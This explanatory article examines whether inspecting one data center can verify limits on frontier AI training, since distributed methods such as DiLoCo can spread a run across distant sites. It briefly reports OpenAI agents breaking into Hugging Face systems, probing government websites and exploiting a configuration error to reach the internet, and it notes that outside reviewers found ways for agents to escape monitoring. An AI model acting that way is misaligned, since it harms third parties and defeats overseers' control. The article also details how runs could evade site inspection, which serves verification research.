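# Training one AI model across several data centers, and what inspecting a single site can still prove

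## What there is to verify, and why inspectors look at data centers

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, and training is the computation that sets those numbers. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train their biggest models on many thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. A frontier run is a training run that uses about as much computation as the largest runs of its time.

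Some researchers expect that governments will want to limit or halt frontier training runs, because the most capable models could do harm on a large scale. A limit agreed between rivals does little if either side can break it without being detected. Proposals for such limits therefore include verification, meaning ways for one party to gain confidence that another is keeping to the rules. Many would send inspectors to data centers, the buildings that house the chips. Whether a visit to one data center can show that a frontier run is under way, or that none is, depends on how much of the run takes place there and on exactly what the developer has claimed.

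### The size and stages of a run

The usual measure of a run is its total FLOP. One FLOP (a "floating-point operation") is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the total is a product of four numbers:

$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{seconds}$$

Training a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would take roughly $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations (FLOP). Each chip peaks at about $10^{15}$ operations per second at the precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they reach 40% of that peak (the utilization). The H100 is an older chip, but it remains a common yardstick, and analysts often express a mixed fleet as a number of H100-equivalents. For comparison, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods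 for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about $10^{25}$ FLOP.

The calculation of total computation does not include the chips' location. Twenty groups of 5,000 chips, each in a different town, can do as much computation in 90 days as 100,000 chips at one site, provided the connections between the groups are good enough to keep utilization at 40%. One group alone would need almost five years.

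Pre-training is the first stage of training and usually the one that requires the most communication between chips. The model learns to predict large amounts of data, and the chips have to keep exchanging results. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model produces attempts, called rollouts, at a task such as fixing a piece of software. A program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference means running a finished model to produce output, such as an answer to a user. Producing a rollout takes the same computation, so on an individual chip, part of an RL run looks a lot like ordinary service to customers.

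Much of the early thinking about verification focused on pre-training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, used a cap on pre-training compute (computing capacity and the work it does) as one of their main examples, partly because a FLOP total is easier to check than danger. They acknowledged that agreements might one day have to cover inference or the stages after pre-training. The training that OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026 was reinforcement learning (RL), one of those later stages.

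### Why chips lead inspectors to data centers

To find a training run, inspectors have to look for the chips rather than the software. The code and model fit on a few disks, and anyone with access can copy them, while chips are much harder to hide or duplicate. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips are highly specialized, that a handful of companies design and make them, and that the most advanced ones come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. A government can also withhold chips, which is hard to do with an idea. If nearly all the chips are accounted for and verifiably doing something harmless, few are left for a secret frontier training run.

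Buyers tend to put the chips together in large numbers, because a big training run is easiest when thousands of them sit close together on fast cables. These sites are easy to notice. A hundred thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw well over 100 megawatts. Wasil and colleagues describe how commercial satellites, which can resolve details smaller than a meter, could spot specialized cooling units and equipment deliveries, and how infrared cameras could detect the heat. Measuring the electricity a facility uses also gives a rough estimate of the FLOP it performs, though they warn that such estimates may catch only large violations.

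There are ways around all of this. A determined government could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data center inside a power plant where its consumption attracts no notice. Wasil and colleagues list these tricks themselves, and they add that remote methods have trouble when a developer spreads its computing over several smaller sites. (A site, here and throughout, is one data center campus at one location, which may hold several buildings.)

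Scher and Thiergart's 2024 proposal relies on inspecting data centers, but they advise against depending too heavily on tracking them. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and probably only a small fraction hold AI chips. Searching for secret ones might work if only facilities with more than about 50,000 chips were a concern, but they would rather track each chip from the factory onwards. One of their reasons is that advances in distributed training, in which separate groups of chips work on one model, will let distant data centers act as one.

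### What an inspection regime would do

In the low-technology version, each country declares the sites that house its AI chips, counts the chips, and keeps a registry of who owns them and where they are. Inspectors then visit and check that a random sample of the listed chips is there. If visits are too rare to catch someone removing chips between them, the regime adds cameras and perimeter controls, and intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically feasible right away but politically hard, since it means letting foreign inspectors in. In their higher-technology alternative, chips report their own location. Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure versions of this were at least two years away when they wrote.

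All of this locates chips but doesn't show what they are computing. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that in their scheme a data center inspection reveals an unauthorized data center, but would probably also need chips that keep activity logs to reveal an unauthorized training run.

To verify how chips are used, Scher and Thiergart propose ruling out facilities that could not support a large run, then checking the rest by compute accounting, which means adding up all the chips a developer can use and explaining what each spent its time on. The developer keeps a record of jobs, and inspectors test it, for instance by re-running a sample of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. Another test is workload classification, which means deciding from evidence such as power consumption whether chips are doing pre-training, RL, inference or something else. The developer then argues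 that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at $10^{26}$ FLOP, and inspectors can explain 95% of the chip-hours at the 100,000-chip site from the earlier example, which would be impressive. Over 90 days, the other 5% comes to about 11 million chip-hours, enough for $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The site passes because this is less than a sixth of the cap, even though it is more compute than went into a leading model of 2024.

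How good the accounting has to be depends on who might cheat. Scher and Thiergart assume a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion, and they want verification to make a violation vastly harder, for example by stretching a prohibited run to more than 100 times its normal length. They say most of the methods they survey need years of research before anyone could use them. The more familiar tools, staff interviews and whistleblower protections, are closer to ready.

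### Three claims a developer might make

"We are not training" can mean several things, and the evidence each one requires is different.

- "No run above size X." This is a claim about a total. To check it, an inspector has to know which chips contributed to a run, and for how long, from its first day. A run that is under the limit today may be over it next month.
- "This run has stopped." Here the inspector has to identify a particular run and the chips it was using, and then establish that the work has ceased and has not moved elsewhere. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training (checkpoints), so a run can halt in one building and pick up in another.
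- "No frontier training anywhere." This covers every chip the developer can use, including rented ones and ones nobody declared. No amount of evidence from one site can establish it, although one site could disprove it.

A developer can stop a particular run while training three others, or stay under a size limit without stopping anything. Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not evidence for the others, but public statements about pauses make them easy to confuse because "paused training" can describe any of them.

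### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A real case occurred at OpenAI in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of AI agents (models that act through software tools) when the agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later halted some of its training to tighten security.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Other research and work on products for customers also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had also stopped some inference. Right after the incident, it suspended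 frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or reach the internet through tools, and then decided case by case which workloads could restart.

Two weeks later, OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), named after the model it was preparing to release. It reported that the large RL run had restarted on August 28 under new security requirements, while some smaller experimental runs were still waiting. OpenAI had described the run as "planned" in August but "restarted" in September, so it is unclear whether the chips had begun work before the hold. It is also unclear when the two-week pause began. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) places the first halt in July, and OpenAI did not answer when Shepparton News asked for the date.

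The second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It covered OpenAI's most capable models, and the company said it would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on October 1 and that OpenAI disclosed this about three weeks later, on October 23. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it resumed RL training and internal inference of its frontier models. An 11-day pause ending on October 1 would have begun on September 20, but the Los Angeles Times report dates the decision to halt to Friday, September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had misbehaved on government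 websites.

OpenAI defined both pauses by kinds of training and by models, and neither of its two posts on the first pause names a site. The hold on the large RL run comes closest to a claim that a particular run had stopped. Otherwise, OpenAI claimed that a category of work had stopped while neighboring categories continued. An inspector who visited an OpenAI data center in mid-August would presumably have found busy chips, which would have been consistent with either compliance or a breach. To tell which, the inspector would have needed to know which job each group of chips was running, and for which model.

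News searches turn up no outside check that the training had actually stopped, though one may have happened in private. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), but this was notice of a product delay, not a check on training. Earlier in the year, two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review and found ways for agents to escape monitoring. According to The Straits Times, they had not verified OpenAI's fixes. In November, with both pauses over, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside groups would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*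 (2026) called the assessors' access narrow. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, according to OpenAI's statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi.

A rival or government that wanted more than OpenAI's word about its pauses would have had to start from a statement about training runs and search data centers for those runs. None of this is a reason to think OpenAI misdescribed the pauses. It had promised nobody a verified halt, and it had its own reasons to stop.

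Site-by-site verification means checking a limit on AI training by inspecting data centers separately and judging each on what inspectors find there. It works best when each training run takes place in a single building. Google, Microsoft and others have described training one model across linked sites, or building the networks to do it. In the earlier example, a site passed inspection with 5% of its chip-hours unexplained. Seven such sites would each pass, but their combined unexplained hours would be enough for a run above the $10^{26}$ cap.

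## How one training run is divided between distant sites

The unexplained hours at seven sites add up to a prohibited run only if chips at all seven can train the same model. The sites can exchange results after every training step, which requires very fast links. They can also train separately for many steps and combine their work occasionally. This works over much slower links, but it changes how the model learns, so researchers have had to test whether the resulting model is as good as one trained with exchanges at every step.

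### One step of training across two sites

Language models learn from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step, the chips process a batch of tokens and then slightly adjust the model's numbers, called parameters. A large run can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

The simplest way for two sites to share a step is data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. A step goes like this:

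1. The training software splits the batch. If the sites are equally powerful and the batch has 60 million tokens, each site gets 30 million.
2. Each site runs its tokens through its copy of the model and measures how wrong the predictions were. From this it computes a gradient, which gives, for every parameter, the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error.
3. The sites send each other their gradients and average them.
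4. Both sites apply the same averaged gradient, so their copies are identical again and the next step can begin.

In symbols, if $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two gradients, $\theta$ is the list of parameters and $\gamma$ is the learning rate (how far to move in each step), then in the simplest case

$$g = \tfrac{1}{2}(g_A + g_B), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \gamma\, g$$

The average of the two half-batch gradients equals the gradient of the whole batch, so the two sites produce the same model, apart from rounding, that one site would have produced from the same data. The only loss is the time the chips spend waiting. This version is called synchronous because neither site can start the next step until the exchange is complete.

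Site A has the entire model and does everything an ordinary training run does. Someone estimating the run's total FLOP from site A's chips alone would get half the true figure.

### Why other ways of splitting the work stay inside a site

A frontier model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so developers also have to split the model. Tensor parallelism divides individual matrix multiplications among several chips. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few of the model's layers, and each group passes its intermediate results to the next. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an October 2025 study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses both methods inside each data center and only data parallelism between data centers.

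Tensor parallelism works poorly over long distances because the chips have to exchange data so often. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and the chips combine partial results twice per layer on the way forward and twice on the way back. Each group of tokens then requires 400 exchanges, one after another. Over 1,130 km of fiber, a signal takes about 5.65 milliseconds to arrive, so the chips would wait about 2.3 seconds in total. More bandwidth would not shorten the wait, which would recur for every group of tokens in the batch.

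Pipeline parallelism is less demanding, since results pass only from one block of layers to the next. A developer could in principle place consecutive blocks at different sites. But then the results for every portion of the batch would have to cross the link, a correction would have to come back, and any interruption would quickly leave both sites idle. With data parallelism, each site works alone for most of a step.

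### How much bandwidth the exchange needs

The time for one exchange has two parts:

$$\text{exchange time} = (5\ \mu\text{s} \times \text{km of fiber}) + \frac{\text{bits sent}}{\text{bandwidth}}$$

The time it takes to send data between sites has two parts. The first is the distance delay. Light travels through glass fiber at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each kilometer adds roughly 5 microseconds. The second is the time it takes to put all the bits onto the line.

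In a hypothetical training run, two sites 1,130 km apart train a model with 2 trillion parameters, and each step takes 5 seconds of computing. If the software stores each gradient value in 16 bits, each site must send 32 trillion bits (32 terabits) per exchange. The bandwidth required depends heavily on how often the sites exchange gradients and whether the chips wait for each exchange to finish.

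| How the sites exchange | Time available | Bandwidth needed each way |
|---|---|---|
| Every step; chips wait, adding 5% to the step | 0.25 seconds | about 130 Tbit/s |
| Every step; exchange fully overlaps computing | 5 seconds | 6.4 Tbit/s |
| Every 100 steps; chips wait, adding 5% overall | 25 seconds | about 1.3 Tbit/s |
| Every 100 steps; sending spread evenly over all of them | 500 seconds | 64 Gbit/s |

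The second row is an ideal. The gradients for the model's last layers are ready first, so the software can start sending them while the chips are still computing the others. But the gradients for the first layers are only ready at the end of a step, so in strictly synchronous training some of the exchange has to happen after the computation finishes. The last two rows require a different training method, because the two copies of the model drift apart when they run for 100 steps without synchronizing.

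Distance hardly matters in any of these cases. In the first row, the signal delay takes less than 6 of the 250 milliseconds. Even if the sites were on opposite sides of the planet, with 20,000 km of fiber between them, the required bandwidth would only rise from about 130 to about 210 Tbit/s. An inspector therefore can't rule out a partner site just because it is far away.

The 130 Tbit/s is about two thirds of the capacity Epoch AI gives for MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. That capacity is easier to provide on land. By Epoch AI's figures, one pair of fibers can carry 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s each, or about 51 Tbit/s, so three of the 144 pairs in a standard cable would be enough. Epoch AI estimates that burying fiber costs around $53,000 per kilometer, which comes to about $60 million for the whole distance. The 64 Gbit/s in the last row would fill less than a tenth of one channel.

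With more than two sites, the usual method is to arrange them in a ring. Each site passes pieces of the gradient to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes on the sum. Each of $n$ sites sends $2(n-1)/n$ times the size of the gradient. This factor is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight, and it stays below 2 however many sites are added.

### A 10-gigawatt run on paper

Epoch AI's study applies this arithmetic to a run far larger than any so far. Nobody has built the system it describes. The study divides the run among many sites because very few places can supply 10 gigawatts to one new customer, while many gas power plants sit idle for most of the year. Epoch AI picked 23 of these plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data center next to each, with 4,800 km of fiber connecting the data centers.

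The 23 sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GB200-generation chips. At 30% of their peak speed, the chips could perform $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in about 100 days. Epoch AI assumes that the developer would use all of this compute to pre-train one model on 2,000 trillion tokens of data. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for any given token.

The batch size determines how much time the sites have for each exchange. Epoch AI assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which makes about 1.8 million steps of just under 5 seconds each. It allows an extra 5%, or 250 milliseconds per step, for synchronization. A full set of 16-bit gradients is about 1.15 petabits. Because Epoch AI's design sends data around the ring in both directions at once, each link carries only about one full set each way, which takes about 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second. The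 distance delay adds 24 milliseconds, for a total of about 214, which is within the 250 allowed.

A link of that size has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, but it would cost little compared with the data centers and their servers. Laying the fiber would cost around $290 million, and the network switches $120 million. Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion, so the network adds less than 1% to that, and the servers would cost another $150 billion or so. Epoch AI expects trouble with permits for laying cable across state lines and with the extra engineering needed to keep such a spread-out system running.

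Several of the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. One is that the chips sit idle for the whole exchange, although they could keep computing during part of it. Another is that the run is all pre-training, although much of the computing in a real run would probably go to producing rollouts and synthetic data, which are easier to spread across sites.

The assumed batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, by contrast, is optimistic. It is extrapolated from published research on how large a batch can get before the extra data stops helping. The largest batch used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published training details, was 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, the same 100-day run would have steps of about 0.27 seconds, and 5% of that is 14 milliseconds. The signal delay alone is 24 milliseconds, so no amount of bandwidth would keep the run within the 5% allowance unless the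 exchange overlapped with computing. Epoch AI also assumes that coordination inside each data center is already solved, and it acknowledges that these particular power plants would probably not be available.

The study makes a good case that fiber is affordable, but a weaker one that the whole run would work as planned. Epoch AI expects companies to build single campuses as large as the local power supply allows, and to link distant ones only when they have no other option. It describes Google's use of data parallelism across nearby buildings for Gemini 2.5 as the same basic strategy as training across distant campuses.

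Even its smallest site would perform more than $10^{27}$ FLOP over the 100 days, over ten times the $10^{26}$ cap in the earlier example, so inspectors would be unlikely to dismiss it as too small to matter. Epoch AI considered using 1,000 or more sites and concluded that very small data centers offer little advantage "except perhaps for concealing them".

### DiLoCo: synchronizing less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, in 2023. It is the best-known method for training across slow links. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, and then they combine what they have learned. One round works as follows:

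1. All sites start from the same shared model, $\theta_{\text{old}}$.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for $H$ ordinary steps, called inner steps. For site $m$ this produces a new model $\theta_m$.
3. Each site subtracts its new model from the old one. The difference, $\Delta_m = \theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m$, is called a pseudo-gradient or outer gradient.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the shared model. This is the outer update.
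5. Every site replaces its copy with the updated model, and the next round begins.

For $M$ sites, the last part is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \Delta_m, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \text{OuterOpt}(\theta_{\text{old}}, \Delta)$$

If the outer optimizer just subtracted $\Delta$, the new model would be the plain average of the sites' models. DiLoCo normally adds momentum, so each update also moves in the direction of previous rounds' updates, which gives noticeably better models than averaging.

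A pseudo-gradient has as many numbers as an ordinary gradient, but the sites send it only once every $H$ steps. With $H = 100$, they exchange 1% as much data. The result is no longer equivalent to training at one site, because each inner step uses only one site's data and the copies of the model differ by the end of a round. Researchers can only find out whether the final model is worse by training models both ways.

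In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) at Google compared DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on models between 35 million and 10 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, a measure of prediction error on text held back from training, and fitted scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting how loss changes as models grow. DiLoCo's copies of the model synchronized every 30 steps. The table shows the difference in loss between the two methods, and a minus sign means DiLoCo did better.

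| Model size (parameters) | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

DiLoCo does worse with more copies of the model, but the loss in quality shrinks as the model gets larger. If this continued up to frontier size, a developer could split a run between a few sites with almost no loss in quality.

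I would not read much into the small win at 10 billion parameters, though.

Charles and colleagues tuned the settings of the smaller models by trial and error, but for the two largest sizes they used settings predicted by their scaling laws. For DiLoCo with a single copy at 10 billion parameters, switching between their two prediction methods changed the loss by about 0.8%, several times the gap between DiLoCo and data parallelism. It is therefore fairer to describe the results of DiLoCo and data parallelism as roughly equal.

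Charles and colleagues also varied how often the copies synchronized, from every step to every 300 steps. Synchronizing at every step performed worst. Among the longer intervals, loss rose gradually as the interval grew, but more slowly for larger models. They then simulated the bandwidth needed for a model with 405 billion parameters and 26-second steps. Data parallelism needed about 324 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. DiLoCo needed 34 Gbit/s when synchronizing every 100 steps and 13 Gbit/s when synchronizing every 300. The team did not train a model of that size, so these figures cover only the network.

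### Sending the model in pieces

The original DiLoCo reduces the total data sent but still sends it in bursts. In the 2-trillion-parameter example, the sites would exchange nothing for 500 seconds and then have 32 terabits to send at once. If the chips wait for the transfer, the link has to run at 1.3 Tbit/s to keep the delay to 5%, and it is idle the rest of the time.

Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version of DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. With 100 fragments and 100 steps per round, the sites would send one fragment per step. They also keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later. This lowers the required bandwidth towards the 64 Gbit/s average. But the sites still have to synchronize on a shared schedule, so one slow or broken site can delay the rest.

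*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, which Google published in April 2026, where groups of chips no longer have to train in lockstep. Each group, called a "learner", has its own copy of the model and trains continuously on its own share of the data. A "syncer" collects fragments from the learners, merges them, and sends back the updated version without waiting for every learner. In most of the experiments, it could proceed with a fragment from only one learner, although it paused briefly, when there was time to spare, to let others catch up. It gave more weight to learners that had processed more tokens since the last merge.

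In the biggest geographical test, eight learners in four regions of the United States (one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains) trained a model with 12 billion parameters. Training ran at about the same speed as on the same system in a single data center. Ordinary data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), puts the bandwidth at 2 to 5 Gbit/s and describes this as achievable over existing internet connections between facilities.

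The formula above accounts for most of the gap in speed. A full set of 16-bit gradients for 12 billion parameters is 192 gigabits, which takes 38 seconds to send at 5 Gbit/s, and data parallelism has to send at least that much at every step. The team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large synchronous run would reserve far more bandwidth. The test is therefore better evidence that low-bandwidth training works over real distances than it is evidence against data parallelism.

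For a more even comparison, Douillard and colleagues simulated a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps. These are the bandwidths needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time:

| Method | 2 data centers | 8 data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 113 Gbit/s | 198 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit updates | 1.9 Gbit/s | 3.3 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit updates | 0.49 Gbit/s | 0.84 Gbit/s |

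With eight data centers, the new method alone reduces the bandwidth needed to about a sixtieth. Google DeepMind's announcement gives a larger reduction, from 198 to 0.84 Gbit/s, because it also includes compressing each number from 16 bits to 4. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, compressing to 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09%, while compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

### Failures, borrowed chips and mixed hardware

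Google decoupled the learners mainly for reliability. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system with 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In ordinary synchronous training, each failure can stop the whole run.

Douillard and colleagues simulated this situation and measured goodput, the share of the chips' time that goes into useful training. With eight learners, goodput was 88%. Data parallelism reached 58% if the software could continue with fewer chips after a failure, and 27% if it couldn't. The announcement compares the 88% only with the 27%, which makes the new method's advantage look larger than it would beside the 58%. The advantage is also smaller in smaller systems. At 150,000 chips, the figures were 98%, 88% and 72%. The team chose the simulated failure rate and numbers of chips for illustration, and the real experiments ran on about a thousand chips.

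Learners can also join and leave during a run. In one experiment, the team kept four learners running throughout and at times added up to twelve more, to simulate spare capacity available at night. The run finished in 62% of the usual time, with the same total computation and similar quality. In another experiment, learners with two generations of Google's chips trained one model together. A site could therefore contribute to a run for a few hours a day, on older chips, and spend the rest of its time on something else. An inspector who came while the site was doing other work would find no trace of the run on the chips.

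The syncer needs no AI chips, because merging fragments is simple arithmetic that ordinary processors can handle. A count of AI chips could therefore miss the one part of the system that communicates with every learner.

The order in which learners report depends on failures and network delays, so two runs with the same data would normally give slightly different models. The syncer can record these events on a "tape", and replaying the tape reproduces the run bit for bit. This could help inspectors, because checks that re-run a sample of a developer's declared work would need such a record, though the developer would be the one keeping it.

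### How far the tests reach

Douillard and colleagues compared models of up to 9 billion parameters trained with Decoupled DiLoCo and with data parallelism. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 on a set of text benchmarks against 67.8 for data parallelism, and 55.3 against 56.2 on vision benchmarks. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens also performed about equally well with either method, including under simulated failures.

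By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so the 5-billion-parameter run used about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, around 10,000 times less than the 100,000-chip run described earlier. Other groups have trained larger models with related methods. Douillard and colleagues cite Covenant-72B, a 2026 project that pre-trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Still, neither Google paper tests whether a model with trillions of parameters, trained for months on hundreds of thousands of real chips, would match one trained synchronously. The trend with size is encouraging for DiLoCo, but applying it to a run that large means extrapolating over several orders of magnitude.

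A company that can pay for fiber doesn't have to rely on that extrapolation, since synchronous data parallelism produces the same model wherever the chips are. The uncertainty matters most for developers without such links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* examines one such group, projects that pool computers over the internet. It concludes that frontier-scale training is technically feasible for them but that they are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. A large company or a government with chips in many places would not have that problem.

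If the 100,000 chips divided among twenty towns trained the 2-trillion-parameter model and synchronized every 100 steps, each town would send about 61 terabits every 500 seconds, or 122 Gbit/s on average. That is less than a sixth of the capacity of one 800 Gbit/s channel on a fiber. Each town's chips could also hold the model in memory, since its parameters and the optimizer's working data need the memory of only a few hundred H100s, and each town has 5,000.

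It is an open question how training with twenty copies would affect the model's quality, since neither Google team tried that many. Douillard and colleagues tested at most sixteen, on a 2-billion-parameter model. Going from eight copies to sixteen left the model's text scores unchanged but lowered its average vision score from 37.6 to 33.6. The researchers expect larger models and more training data to reduce this drop.

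## What companies have disclosed about training across sites

Theory and small experiments suggest that companies could split a frontier training run between distant sites, but they don't show whether any company has done so. Most of the evidence on that comes from the companies themselves, in technical reports, interviews and press releases, and its quality varies a lot.

The best evidence is a company's statement that it trained a named model across several data centers, since this means that a real run took place. A demonstration, in which engineers split a test run between sites and measure how well it goes, is weaker because it shows only that the method works at the size they tried. A network that a company has built or advertised for distributed training is weaker still, because it could carry either a frontier run or other traffic.

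In company disclosures, two "data centers" can be neighboring buildings on one site. A "cluster" is a group of chips on one fast network, and one campus can hold several clusters.

### Named models

The oldest clear case is Gemini Ultra, the largest model in Google's first Gemini family, released in December 2023. *Gemini* (2023), by Google's Gemini Team, reports that the model was trained on a large fleet of TPUv4s, AI chips designed by Google, in multiple data centers. The team divided the model among the chips inside each 4,096-chip "SuperPod" and used data parallelism between SuperPods, including those in different data centers. Training was synchronous, so it didn't depend on anything like DiLoCo. The team reported that Google's network had enough bandwidth and a short enough delay to support synchronous training.

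A single program could direct the entire run, so most of the buildings involved need not contain that program. The team avoided relying on regular checkpoints saved to disk because they would have slowed down a run of this size. Instead, it kept spare copies of the model in the chips' memory and recovered from an intact copy after a hardware failure. An inspector who searched one building's disks for a series of checkpoints might therefore find few, even in the middle of a frontier run.

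Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that Google had trained the model "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", but declined to say how many locations it used. "Multiple data centers" could have meant several buildings on one campus, while "sites" usually means separate campuses. If Kurian used the word that way, this is the strongest public statement that a company has trained a leading model on more than one campus.

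Neither the technical report nor Kurian gave a distance. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), by analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware and data centers, identifies two regions where Google had grouped its largest AI campuses, one in Ohio and one around the border of Iowa and Nebraska. In the second region, three sites were about 15 miles from each other and a fourth was about 50 miles away. According to the analysts, Google's software could divide a synchronous run between campuses within a region. They didn't establish which campuses trained Gemini Ultra, and Google's technical report doesn't confirm their account. If they are right, inspecting a Gemini run could require separate inspections of several sites, all within about an hour's drive.

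Google's technical reports on Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 also describe training in multiple data centers. Epoch AI interprets the Gemini 2.5 description as referring to nearby buildings, which is consistent with SemiAnalysis's account. The Gemini models are good evidence that Google can train frontier models across data centers, though not that it has done so over hundreds of kilometers.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, needed more compute than any one cluster could provide, according to Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect. In a video quoted in Lockwood's technical notes, *GPT 4.5*, he said the team therefore had to switch to "multicluster training". OpenAI also wrote in *Introducing GPT-4.5* that it had trained the model on Microsoft's Azure AI supercomputers, in the plural. Neither statement settles whether the training run crossed between sites, because two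 clusters or supercomputers can stand on the same campus.

An OpenAI paper on stabilizing the power use of training also describes synchronous jobs that occupy most of a data center "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid", a passage Lockwood quotes in his notes on multicluster training. This doesn't narrow down the distance between sites much either, because Wisconsin and Georgia, for example, belong to the same large electrical grid.

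Meta has published the most detail about how such a run works. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs (the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI) in one building, and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Meta used data parallelism between buildings, pipeline parallelism between zones of a building, and tensor parallelism only within a zone. As a result, only 11.3% of the network traffic passed between buildings.

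Li and colleagues don't give the exact distance between buildings, but they report that 99% of the traffic between them had a delay of no more than 85 microseconds. At 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, nearly all of this traffic must have traveled less than 17 km, and probably a good deal less, because switches add delay too. *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025), a news report, also suggests short distances. It describes a Meta cluster of 129,000 H100s in five adjacent data centers, which is similar in size to the deployment that Li and colleagues describe and may be the same one.

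Meta trained Llama 4 across several data centers, quite possibly all on one site. If so, an inspector with access to the whole campus could have found all the chips. An inspector allowed into only one of five buildings would have seen roughly a fifth of them, and might have concluded that the run was about a fifth of its true size.

### Demonstrations over longer distances

Nvidia published the best-documented synchronous test over a long distance alongside version 25.02 of its training software. Its engineers first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in one data center in Chicago. They then split the same number of GPUs equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The divided system trained at more than 96% of the original speed.

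Much of this efficiency comes from combining gradients in stages, so that the chips send less data over the long link:

1. Within each data center, the chips add up their gradients. Each chip ends up with one slice of the local total.
2. Chips that hold the same slice in Chicago and Ashburn exchange and combine their results.
3. Within each data center, the chips share the finished slices with each other.

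Without the first step, data from many copies of the model would have to cross between the cities separately. The software also sends the data in chunks while the chips are still computing.

Nvidia measured a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds, about twice the 10 milliseconds or so that a signal would need in a perfectly straight fiber 1,000 km long. The cable must have taken a much longer route, or equipment along the way must have added delay, or both. The extra delay makes it more impressive that the engineers lost less than 4% of the speed.

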